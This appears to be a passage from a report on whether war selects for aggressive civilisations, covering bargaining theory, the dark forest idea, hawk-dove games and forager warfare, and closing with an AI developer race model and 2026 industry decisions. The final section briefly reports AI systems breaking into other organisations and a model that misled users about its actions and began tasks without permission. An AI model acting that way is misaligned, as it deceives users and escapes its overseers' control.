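Sandberg also thinks war is likely at some distances and unlikely at others. In Earth orbit everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous. A missile fired at someone on Mars takes months to arrive, which gives the target time to move. He is less sure about distances between stars, where better ships might make each system easy to reach again. On the largest scales, the expansion of the universe carries rivals out of each other's reach.

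Orbit is the only one of these settings where anyone has practical experience, and analysts disagree even there. According to Inkstick, constellations of thousands of satellites are moving the balance in orbit decisively towards defence. They rely on dispersal, as Millidge's scattered habitats do, but on a smaller scale. Townsend (2018) writes in *Space* that beliefs about the balance determine military doctrine, which determines what the armed forces buy, and that these purchases then reinforce the original beliefs.

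### How certain the defender's advantage is

The conclusion about neighbouring galaxies still holds after the corrections, because it depends on the delay in aiming and the low energy needed to deflect a projectile. It applies only to rivals that are roughly equal. The anonymous critic calls this assumption circular, which goes too far, since an advantage of 60 to 1 would also protect a defender somewhat weaker than its attacker. But civilisations that arise millions of years apart may be very unequal when they meet, and no plausible defensive advantage would protect a civilisation with a single star from one that has filled its galaxy.

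Carlsmith has good reason to doubt confident claims that defenders would win in space. Nobody has tested any of these weapons at the relevant scale, and an unknown technology could favour either side. The commenter on his talk who put the chance of a defensive advantage at perhaps 80% concluded that leaving locusts unchecked might reduce the future's expected value by about 20%, and wanted safeguards against them until the question was settled. The 80% is one person's judgement, and Millidge's analysis does not justify a more precise figure.

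If he is right, who holds each galaxy in the long run depends mainly on who settles it first. He expects wars mostly in galaxies that two groups reach at about the same time, before either can prepare. A civilisation that wanted only paperclips would then do better to use its own galaxy than to invade the next one. Expansionist civilisations would hold most of the universe, and being warlike would add little to their share.

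### Bargains that both sides prefer to war

Even if a civilisation would gain from attacking another, it might gain more from a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever fight when war destroys things that both sides want. They could agree in advance to the division that a war would probably produce, and avoid the losses from fighting.

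Suppose two civilisations dispute a region, the attacker would win it with probability 0.6, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the region in the fighting. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the attacker and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the defender. Any division that gives the attacker between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than war. In general, if the attacker wins with probability p and the losses from fighting are a for the attacker and b for the defender, the acceptable range runs from p − a to p + b. This range has width a + b, so more destructive weapons leave more room for agreement.

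The result holds only if the parties can divide the prize. Territory in space can be divided, since it consists of a great many stars and galaxies. Fearon adds that rivals can usually find a substitute for dividing a prize, such as payments or taking turns, and mentions Mafia families that used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that the real difficulty with indivisible prizes is making an agreement binding, and that indivisibility alone does not explain war.

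Fearon also assumes that neither side likes gambling and that both lose something by fighting. The table shows the example with one assumption changed at a time.

| Situation | Least the attacker will accept | Most the defender will give up | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| The attacker's enjoyment of war cancels its costs | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| The attacker enjoys war enough to gain 0.1 overall | 0.70 | 0.70 | none |
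| The attacker expects to win with probability 0.8, while the defender puts it at 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.50 | none |
| Each extra share is worth less than the last (value = √share) | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Each extra share is worth more than the last (value = share²) | 0.71 | 0.45 | none |

The more an attacker enjoys fighting, the smaller the range of deals both sides would accept, and no such deal exists once its enjoyment outweighs the defender's losses. Until then, enjoying war helps the attacker bargain. The attacker in the second row will not settle for less than 0.6, whereas one that disliked war would accept 0.5. A warlike civilisation could therefore gain territory from its neighbours without fighting, as long as they believed it was willing to fight. Warlike traits could spread this way even if actual wars never leave the attacker better off, and peaceful civilisations have a reason to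 pretend to be fierce.

The last two rows concern what civilisations want. Those with diminishing returns from resources, such as Vallstrom's cooperative societies, have a lot to lose by gambling and can agree on almost any division. A civilisation that values half a galaxy much less than half as much as a whole one may prefer to risk everything.

### Hidden strength and bluffing

Rivals can fail to reach a deal because neither knows how strong or determined the other is. Fearon argues that this ignorance persists, even though they could simply tell each other, because each has a reason to lie. A side that would rather give way than fight will claim to be ready for war, because the claim may win it better terms, so its rival learns nothing from what it says.

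In one of his models, one side chooses how much territory to take, and the other either accepts the loss or goes to war. The attacker in the earlier example has a 0.6 chance of winning. If war is equally likely to cost the defender 0.05 or 0.3, the attacker can take 0.65 of the territory without risking war. If it takes 0.9, a defender with high costs will accept the loss and one with low costs will fight, so the attacker gets an average of (0.9 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.7. The attacker therefore does better by taking 0.9, even with an even chance of war.

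Fearon gives the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 as an example of hidden strength. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not convince Russia of this just by saying so, and revealing its plan of attack would have ruined the plan.

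Civilisations that rely on hidden backups and secret positions face the same difficulty, because they might have to reveal them to prove that they can survive a first strike. A defender could show part of its reserves, or let the rival watch it ward off a harmless test attack. Such signals are convincing only if a weaker civilisation could not send them too.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. At best, Fearon's theory could help to estimate how often civilisations would fight, but not whether two particular ones would.

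### First strikes and rising rivals

Even rivals that know everything about each other may be unable to trust a promise. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings do not help, because whoever is betrayed may not be alive to retaliate.

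The danger depends on how much a side gains by striking first. Suppose each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, whoever wins, and the first to strike wins with a probability of 0.55. Divisions that give each side between 0.45 and 0.55 of the prize are stable, because neither would gain by attacking. If the first striker wins with a probability of 0.95, each side needs at least 0.85 of the prize to prefer peace, and no division can give both that much. No peace can enforce itself when the advantage of striking first is greater than what the two sides together lose by fighting.

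Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been so large on Earth. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme ideas about the value of attacking first, they did not think that one side would always attack whatever the diplomats agreed. They had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. A light-speed weapon aimed at a civilisation confined to one planet might come much closer to the extreme case.

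A rival that is growing stronger can give a civilisation a reason to attack now. Suppose the rival would win a war with probability 0.3 today but 0.7 later, and each side would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. By attacking now, the declining side can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. If it waits, the rival can later force it to accept 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The rival would promise not to use its future strength this way, but nothing would enforce the promise. Even if the rival gave up the whole prize until the balance shifted, the declining side would still do better by attacking unless that period was worth at least half of the entire future.

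A war started for this reason is called a preventive war. Fearon points out that the declining side may start one even if it does not expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it would face later. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. A few centuries of concessions would be worth almost nothing to a civilisation that expects to last billions of years, so a young rival could hardly protect itself by offering them. The motive should fade once both sides have reached the limits of technology and neither is gaining on the other.

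### The effect of slow signals

Light delay makes both kinds of problem worse. Civilisations in galaxies 2.5 million light years apart need five million years to exchange an offer and a reply, and by then the balance of power on which they based the terms may have changed. Each can see only whether the other was keeping the agreement 2.5 million years ago. If one side breaks a treaty, no punishment can reach it for at least five million years.

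But long delays also weaken the case for preventive war. Vallstrom's plan for settling the Milky Way takes about 500,000 years. If a civilisation in Andromeda spotted a promising young species here and fired at once, it would be aiming at planets its rival might have left millions of years earlier. The attack would then fail to stop the rival's rise and would give the survivors a reason to retaliate. Over a distance of 10 light years, the attacker's information would be only 20 years out of date when the attack arrived.

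### The dark forest

The best-known argument for striking first comes from the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin. He compares the universe to a dark forest full of armed hunters, who move silently and shoot anyone they find. National Geographic's *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?* presents the idea as an explanation for why we have not heard from other civilisations, which would all have concluded that revealing their location is too dangerous. The magazine reports that experts consider this explanation less likely than others.

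Liu's hunters face both of Fearon's problems. They cannot tell whether a stranger is peaceful, and asking would reveal their own position. They also could not rely on a peaceful answer, because a weak stranger may become strong and change its mind. These problems alone do not show that the hunters should shoot, because shooting makes a civilisation safer only if it reduces the chance that someone will destroy it.

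Suppose that a civilisation that waits has a 10% chance of being destroyed by another civilisation. Striking first is safer if the strike would almost certainly kill everyone on the other side and nobody else could see it. But if the other civilisation has scattered its habitats, so that a strike is sure to leave survivors, and these have a 20% chance of destroying the attacker in return, striking doubles the danger. *Dark Forest Theory*, a formal version of the argument, likewise finds that a first strike stops being worthwhile if treaties are reliably enforced or if attacks hardly ever succeed.

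The case for attacking is therefore strongest when the targets still live on one planet. Such civilisations pose no immediate danger, so the motive for killing them is preventive, and the attack has to arrive before they spread. If humanity can scatter itself within a thousand years, as Wiblin expects, a beam fired today from more than 1,000 light years away will arrive too late to catch us all in one place.

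Liu's dark forest story also depends on civilisations being naturally hidden. Millidge's blog post *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* objects that this assumption is unstated and gives good reasons to doubt it. A galaxy-spanning civilisation could build telescopes able to pick out forests and coral reefs on planets in nearby galaxies, and any large industry gives off waste heat. Keeping quiet would not protect a living planet from such a civilisation.

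Life on Earth has been visible from afar for hundreds of millions of years, and nobody has destroyed it. Millidge takes this as some evidence that there are no hostile galaxy-spanning civilisations nearby. The evidence is weakened by the fact that nobody on a destroyed planet would be around to consider the question. Attackers might also wait for signs of technology. Only observers within 50 light years could have received radio signals sent a century ago and struck Earth by now, even with an attack travelling at the speed of light. Earth's survival is therefore evidence against attackers that kill all life they find, but little evidence against those that wait for radio signals.

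Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that the presence of many civilisations could prevent the trap of mutual distrust. If we found one close by, we should expect many others that we had not seen. For example, if the nearest is 100 light years away and civilisations are spread evenly, there should be around a thousand within 1,000 light years. An attacker would then have to worry about unseen neighbours as well as its victim. These neighbours might not intervene, for the same reasons that policing over such distances is difficult, but the attacker could not count on that.

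Instead of attacking, a frightened civilisation can also scatter its people and keep hidden reserves, which makes a first strike against it less rewarding without threatening anyone. A giant laser is harder for neighbours to interpret, because the same equipment can serve as a weapon or send power peacefully between stars. A civilisation that disperses before it builds such lasers would give its neighbours less temptation to attack and less reason to fear it.

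## What war has selected for in animals and human societies

Animals have fought over territory and mates for hundreds of millions of years, and they usually stop short of serious harm. In many snake species, males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but hold back when an opponent turns away and exposes its side. Biologists used to explain this restraint by saying that it helped the species survive. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked instead how it could help the individual, since a male that fought to kill might be expected to win more mates and leave more offspring.

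### Hawks, doves and retaliators

*Evolution and Theory of Games*, a London Review of Books review of Maynard Smith's later book, explains the simplest version of their answer, which has two strategies. Hawks fight dangerously, while doves only put on a display and retreat from hawks. Suppose winning a site adds 2 offspring and a serious injury takes away 10. When two hawks meet, one wins and the other gets hurt, so they average (2 − 10) ÷ 2 = −4. Two doves average 1. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets nothing.

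The first hawk among doves does very well, so hawks multiply, but they then meet one another more often. If h is the share of hawks, a hawk's average payoff is 2 − 6h and a dove's is 1 − h. The two are equal when h is 20%, and everyone then averages 0.8. Aggression therefore survives in a minority, even though everyone, including the hawks, would get 1 if they were all doves.

In the hawk-dove game, the stable share of hawks is the value of the prize divided by the harm from an injury, so doves disappear once the value exceeds the harm. If a site is worth 12 and an injury does 10 in harm, hawks average only 1 against one another, while a population of doves would average 6. But a lone dove among hawks gets nothing, so no hawk gains by becoming a dove. A galaxy might likewise be worth more than the harm from a war to a civilisation that had little to lose.

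Other strategies can keep hawks out even when injuries are serious. A retaliator behaves like a dove until another animal attacks it, and then fights like a hawk. An owner-respecter fights for a site it already holds and gives way if the other animal holds it. The table shows the average result for each type, assuming both contestants are equally likely to be the owner.

| Average gain of | against a hawk | against a dove | against a retaliator | against an owner-respecter |
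|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −4 | 2 | −4 | −1 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Retaliator | −4 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Owner-respecter | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1 |

Among retaliators, a hawk averages −4, while doves and retaliators both average 1. The number of doves may therefore drift upwards, but hawks cannot spread until doves make up more than five sixths of the population. Retaliators have trouble spreading when they are rare, however. In the stable mixture of hawks and doves, a retaliator averages 0 because its fights with the few hawks are so damaging.

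Owner-respecters can spread from small numbers, because a rare one averages 0.8 like everybody else and does better as its own kind becomes more common. Their rule works only if both sides agree on who the owner is. Settlers who reached opposite ends of a galaxy at about the same time could each believe they owned it.

Maynard Smith and Price tested a wider range of strategies in computer simulations, with 2,000 contests for each pairing. A win added 60 points and a serious injury subtracted 100, and each dangerous blow had a 10% chance of causing such an injury. In a population of hawks, a hawk averaged −19.5 points. A "mouse", which ran away as soon as it was attacked, averaged +19.5 against hawks because it survived to compete again. In a population of retaliators, hawks averaged −18.1 and retaliators averaged 29.

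Another strategy in the simulation, the prober-retaliator, occasionally attacked to test its opponent, then backed down if the opponent fought back and pressed on if it did not. Probers replaced plain retaliators as the main type once mice exceeded 7% of the population. A prober lives peacefully with opponents that fight back and exploits those that don't, which is close to what this report calls ruthless. The same behaviour could succeed among civilisations if some are undefended.

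Maynard Smith and Price also found two changes that would make the hawk's strategy stable. If a dangerous blow causes serious injury 90% of the time instead of 10%, whoever strikes first nearly always wins. And if an animal fights only once in its life and all its offspring depend on the result, retreating is as bad as being hurt. These exceptions matter for civilisations, which might meet only once and be able to destroy an unprepared planet with one blow. A civilisation with many star systems is in a better position, since it can give up one and survive.

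Looking dangerous can help an animal too. If others avoid reckless fighters, an animal can benefit from faking uncontrollable rage, until so many do it that rivals benefit from calling the bluff. Maynard Smith and Price suggest that musth, a periodic frenzy in male elephants, may work because the dark fluid running down the animal's face cannot be faked. Johnstone (2001), in *Eavesdropping and animal conflict*, extended the hawk-dove game to include bystanders who watch fights and adjust their behaviour towards the contestants. A victory in front of an audience may then be worth more than the contested site, because it can spare the winner later fights.

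### Generosity inside the group and hostility outside it

Unlike animals in the hawk-dove game, which fight for themselves, people in wars risk death for a group, and members who stay at home also benefit. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) asked how a willingness to do this could have evolved. They simulated 20 groups of foragers with 26 adults each. Each person inherited a tendency to be either altruistic or selfish towards the group, and either tolerant or hostile towards outsiders.

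Each generation of the simulation goes through these steps:

- Every group meets another. The more hostile people there are in either group, the more likely the meeting is to be hostile.
- If the meeting is peaceful, tolerant people gain from dealing with tolerant people on the other side.
- If it is hostile, the chance of war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters. Only people who are both altruistic and hostile fight.
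- In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger side wins, it also kills some of the remaining losers, and children of the winners take the places of the dead.
- Altruists then pay 0.01 each to produce a benefit of 0.02 that the whole group shares. People have children in proportion to what they gained, and a quarter of the new generation moves to another group.

If 70% of one group and 50% of another are fighters, a hostile meeting between them leads to war one time in five. If the stronger group wins, half of the losers who survived the fighting also die. Evenly matched groups do not go to war.

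Altruism and hostility to outsiders both reduce a person's own number of children. Selfish people share the common benefit without contributing to it, and hostile people miss the gains from peaceful contact. If everyone in the other group is tolerant, each tolerant person gains 0.026, more than twice what an altruist gives up. Choi and Bowles found that neither trait could have evolved alone under such conditions, but that the two could have evolved together, because groups containing many people with both traits took over their neighbours' sites.

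The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people were parochial altruists, meaning they were generous to their own group and hostile to others, and 24% of meetings were hostile. In the hostile state, two thirds of people were parochial altruists, three quarters of meetings were hostile, and war killed 3.6% of the population each generation. The switch from peace to hostility could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, and the population sometimes switched back.

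Wars were most frequent when between 40% and 70% of people were parochial altruists. Above 70%, groups tended to be evenly matched and had less reason to attack. A world full of hostile groups may therefore have fewer wars than one with both strong and weak groups.

The model leaves out people who tolerate outsiders but will defend their group. Its tolerant altruists never fight, even when a neighbour attacks. The advantage it gives to hostility might therefore come from readiness to defend the group, which doesn't require hostility. Retaliators in the hawk-dove game, for example, are peaceful but fight back when attacked. Choi and Bowles stress that they have not shown that genes for these traits exist, and they note that teaching and experience can redirect or override hostility to outsiders.

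### How often ancestral foragers killed one another

War can drive selection only if it kills enough individuals to affect who leaves descendants. *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (Bowles, 2009) collected estimates from 15 archaeological studies and 8 studies of foragers in historical times. On average, war caused about 14% of deaths, but the share varied widely. It was 46% at one burial ground in Nubia, in the Nile valley, and 3% at another nearby, while a site in Niger showed no war deaths.

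Bowles then calculated how costly an altruistic trait could be and still spread because it helped groups win. In a slightly simplified form, his result is:

largest cost = 4 × D × W × (F ÷ (1 − F) + 1 ÷ n)

D is the share of deaths caused by war, and W measures how much extra altruists help a group win. F is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups, and n is the number of adults in a group. For the Tiwi of northern Australia, Bowles used D = 0.10, W = 2, F = 0.04 and n = 26, which gives about 0.064. An altruistic trait could therefore reduce its bearers' expected offspring by about 6% and still spread. Without conflict between groups, even a 3% reduction would shrink altruists from 90% of a group to 10% in about 150 generations.

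Nobody can measure W for prehistoric groups. If W is 2, a group with 10 percentage points fewer altruists than its opponent suffers one and a half times as many deaths, which is plausible but remains an assumption. The death counts could be too high, because archaeologists may be keener to publish burials with signs of violence, or too low, because many arrow wounds leave no mark on bone.

Fry and Söderberg (2013) came to a very different view of forager violence in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*. They examined all 148 killings recorded in the main early accounts of 21 nomadic forager societies. In more than half, one person killed one other person, often over a lover, an insult or an earlier murder. Three of the societies had no recorded killings, and only two killings were over borders or resources.

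| | Tiwi | The other 20 societies | All 21 societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded killings | 69 | 79 | 148 |
| Killings in disputes between groups | 38 (55%) | 12 (15%) | 50 (34%) |
| Killings from interpersonal motives | 24 (35%) | 50 (63%) | 74 (50%) |

Fry and Söderberg conclude that most of these killings were homicides and only a minority were acts of war. They also explain why nomads would seldom go to war. Nomadic groups are small, many people have relatives in neighbouring groups, nobody can order others to fight, and there is little to steal. People who quarrel can move apart. Fry and Söderberg also criticise Bowles for including deaths in massacres by ranchers and settlers.

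In *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, Bowles (2013) points out that he had measured the share of all deaths that came from conflicts between groups, the quantity his formula requires, while Fry and Söderberg counted the share of killings. He recalculated his average without the two estimates affected by attacks from non-foragers, and it fell only from 14% to 13%. The Tiwi, who look exceptionally violent in Fry and Söderberg's sample, were below the average in his.

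He also argues that their sample understates ancient warfare because it excludes settled foragers, who lived in rich places worth fighting over, and ignores archaeology. The societies in it all lived under states that tried to suppress fighting, at a time when the climate was much steadier than in the Ice Age. These are good objections to using the sample as a picture of prehistory, but they don't show that his own sample is representative.

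The two sets of findings can both be true. If one death in ten is a killing, and 15% of killings happen in conflicts between groups, as in the 20 societies other than the Tiwi, then war causes 1.5% of deaths. With the other numbers unchanged, a trait could still spread under Bowles's formula even if it reduced its carriers' reproductive success by about 1%. War could therefore have shaped human behaviour even if most killings were personal. Whether it did remains open. In *Myths About the Evolution of War*, Glowacki describes researchers as still divided between those who think war has deep evolutionary roots and those who think it is recent.

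### War and the spread of large states

Written history offers a better record, and culture can change much faster than genes. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) simulates the growth of states across Africa, Europe and Asia. Large states need institutions that hold strangers together, and these take effort to maintain. In the simulation, societies with more of these institutions tend to defeat their neighbours and impose their own institutions on the losers.

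The simulation's inputs include where people farmed, how rugged the land was, and how military technology spread. Horse-based warfare was especially important because it spread from the nomads of the Eurasian steppe to nearby farming societies and made war more intense there. The simulation therefore produces large states in those regions first.

NIMBioS, an American research institute that took part in the work, compared the simulation's results with the historical map from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. Turchin writes in *Can Math Explain History* that the simulation explained about two thirds of the variation in where and when large societies arose. Turchin and colleagues report that it explained only 16% without the spread of military technology.

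This is a good fit for a simple model, but it doesn't prove that war was the cause. The researchers supplied the historical spread of military technology as an input, so the model did not have to predict it. Trade, ideas and diseases also crossed the steppe, and any of them might have affected nearby societies. The simulation matches the earlier centuries better than the later ones, when trade may have done more to spread customs and hold large states together.

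Later work supports part of the argument. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020) found that large societies were more common where people had farmed for longer and where the steppe was closer. How naturally suitable the land was for farming made no difference. However, the researchers used distance from the steppe as a stand-in for the intensity of war, so the objection about trade and ideas still applies.

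Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, built a model in which states conquer one another and sometimes collapse. Competition alone did not determine which states would grow, because he had to add several advances in military and farming efficiency at particular times and places to reproduce the historical record.

Larger states do not seem to have driven military invention either. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, found that military technology developed with world population, contact between regions, ironworking and horse riding, and that the size of individual states mattered little. Much of this research relies on the same source, Seshat, a databank on past societies that Turchin helped to found. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical approaches to history, identifies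 eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which use Seshat.

Even if war built large states, the trait that spread was the ability to organise millions of people. Conquest can carry that ability to new places, but a threatened neighbour can also copy it, as in Schmookler's parable of the tribes. In *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution*, Turchin and Gavrilets (2021) count war, cultural exchange and selective imitation among the important processes.

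### Turchin on meeting aliens

In his blog post *Aliens*, Turchin applies his view of history to contact with extraterrestrials. He accepts that a person's risk of dying by violence has fallen at least tenfold over several thousand years, but disagrees with people who infer from this that an advanced civilisation would be peaceful. He thinks violence fell mainly because people began to cooperate in larger groups, which suppressed fighting inside them. Wars between societies became larger, even though they killed a smaller share of the population.

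Turchin adds that wars between culturally different peoples have been much more likely to end in atrocities. Most people are reluctant to kill other humans and have to persuade themselves that the enemy is not really human. Aliens would not need to persuade themselves that we are a different species. He expects that aliens who evolved under similar pressures would probably have no scruples about exterminating humanity. Even aliens who held all life sacred might force their own way of life on us, as European conquerors did in the Americas.

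Turchin claims only that violence is possible. His reasoning gives strong grounds for doubting that a society at peace internally would be kind to outsiders, but weaker grounds for expecting it to attack them, since even a society without scruples would need a reason to attack. One reader doubted that humans have anything aliens would want. Turchin answered that Earth is "prime real estate" for carbon-based life, and the reader replied that most planets like it probably have no technological species and would be easier to take. A planet like Earth might attract living settlers, but machines that build from asteroids would have little use for it.

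Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, compared 73 societies and found little or no sign that larger and more centralised ones were either more or less indiscriminate in which enemies they killed in war.

The research on groups and states therefore suggests that war can favour people who cooperate closely with one another and are hostile to outsiders. Belligerence towards everyone does not have the same advantage, because a group whose members fight one another will struggle to raise an army. Kindness towards everyone does badly if it includes refusing to fight back. A group that cooperates, trades with its neighbours and defends itself might do as well as a hostile one, but Choi and Bowles did not test such a group.

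### Civilisations that are few, distant and designed

Selection on Earth acted over many rounds of conflict. Choi and Bowles ran their simulation for thousands of generations, and every group met another in each generation. Civilisations that arose separately may meet only once, which leaves selection little to act on. But one of the main reasons animals show restraint is the prospect of later opportunities, and a single decisive meeting removes it. Rare meetings therefore weaken the case that war will breed hostile civilisations, but they give no reason to expect a particular meeting to be peaceful.

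The winners in these models take over neighbouring land, and military inventions spread through contact. Civilisations in different galaxies would find it harder to conquer or copy one another, so hostility would bring them little territory. They would also gain much less from friendly dealings than neighbouring foragers do, since goods and messages take millions of years to arrive, so hostility would lose them little trade. Conditions between settlements a few light years apart are much closer to those on Earth.

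The largest difference from human societies is that a civilisation could design its members. In Choi and Bowles's model, selfish people have more children than altruists in the same group, and only war offsets this. Designers could make every member cooperative from the start and prevent selfish variants from spreading. In Bowles's formula, F, the share of variation that lies between groups, would then be close to 1, and cooperation could survive with hardly any war. A machine that can be restored from a backup also has much less to lose than a human soldier when it risks destruction for its group.

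Such a civilisation could cooperate without being hostile to strangers, but it would not automatically be tolerant. Designers who evolved as parochial altruists might build their own suspicion of outsiders into everything they made, and accurate copying would then preserve that suspicion long after the wars that produced it.

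## Whether the least cautious AI developer wins

A similar selection argument can be made about companies that develop AI. If precautions take time, and the first company to build very powerful AI gains a permanent lead, the company that takes the fewest precautions may determine the outcome for everyone. Aggression here means taking risks with safety rather than attacking rivals. A developer may take such risks with good intentions, for instance because it fears what a rival would do with the technology.

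The argument that the least cautious developer wins depends on precautions slowing developers down significantly and on some form of lock-in. If precautions hardly slow a developer down, a careful one can keep up, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do with the Locusts. If the lead is temporary, a careful developer that comes second can still catch up.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the pressure on two competing economies into a formula:

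security of one side = its own AI capability − ψ × the other side's AI capability

Here ψ is a positive number that measures how intense the rivalry is. A side that pauses to work on safety becomes less secure if the other carries on, so both choose less safety than would be best for the world. But the formula has no term for accidents, so a reckless side keeps the same score however likely it is to lose control of its AI. This makes it unsurprising that recklessness is an advantage in the model.

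### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, include the danger of an accident. Their model works as follows:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ. The team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
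- This AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e. The number e is its enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a team can easily overtake a more skilled one by skipping precautions.

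Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than seeing a rival win. However, it had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With µ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% risk of disaster. The table gives the risk in other cases with µ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

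| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between teams reduces the danger in every case, and adding teams increases it. Knowledge of capabilities also increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a small lead takes few precautions.

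More teams can reduce the risk if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take chances in this situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The least careful team does not win in any of these cases. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all take the same precautions and the most capable one wins. If each knows its own capability, the most capable team takes the most precautions and still wins. The model shows how competition can make everyone less careful, much as Schmookler's peaceful tribes have to imitate the aggressor. Careless developers would replace careful ones only if developers differed in caution to begin with and kept their habits under pressure.

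Suppose two teams draw their capabilities from the same range, but one always works at a safety level of 0.75 and the other at 0.25.

| Outcome | Risk-taking matters a lot (µ = 1) | Skill matters more (µ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The careless team finishes first | 87.5% | 59.5% |
| The careless team finishes first and its AI works | 22% | 15% |
| The careful team finishes first and its AI works | 9% | 30% |
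| Disaster | 69% | 55% |

The careless team is more likely to finish first in both cases, but when skill matters more, the careful team is twice as likely to end up with an AI that works. As with the self-destruction filter, some reckless competitors eliminate themselves, but here the careful team may suffer the same disaster.

### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic, which makes Claude, began as a more safety-focused alternative to OpenAI. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, its Responsible Scaling Policy requires additional safeguards as models reach specified levels of capability and risk. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*,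 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Similarly, the leader in the race model takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

Some employees also thought competition was undermining safety. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, the Anthropic scientist Jacob Coxon resigned in September and warned that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Jon Benton, who had left shortly before, said AI companies were underinvesting in safety. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in 2026 where AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations. We would expect this many similar failures if competition had made everyone less careful, but they could also be due to the difficulty of testing a new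 technology.

Other decisions were more cautious. In August, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks because of safety risks it had found in its next model, Astra (Miranda, 2026, *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*). In September it paused training of advanced models again and cancelled the October release of an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra. That model had failed safety and honesty tests, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). It misled users about its actions more often than its predecessor did, and it began tasks without asking permission (InfoCity, 2026, *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности*).

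Anthropic wrote in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, for several weeks. On 30 November it postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted this delay of at least six weeks, and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and a six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

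These decisions show that companies in fierce competition will sometimes give up time and sales for safety, but the losses were limited. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, soon after the August pause, and InfoCity reports that OpenAI plans to build further models on the base of the one it withheld. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during its delay and will make up for part of the lost time. No leading developer is yet known to have stopped long enough to fall clearly behind and stay there.

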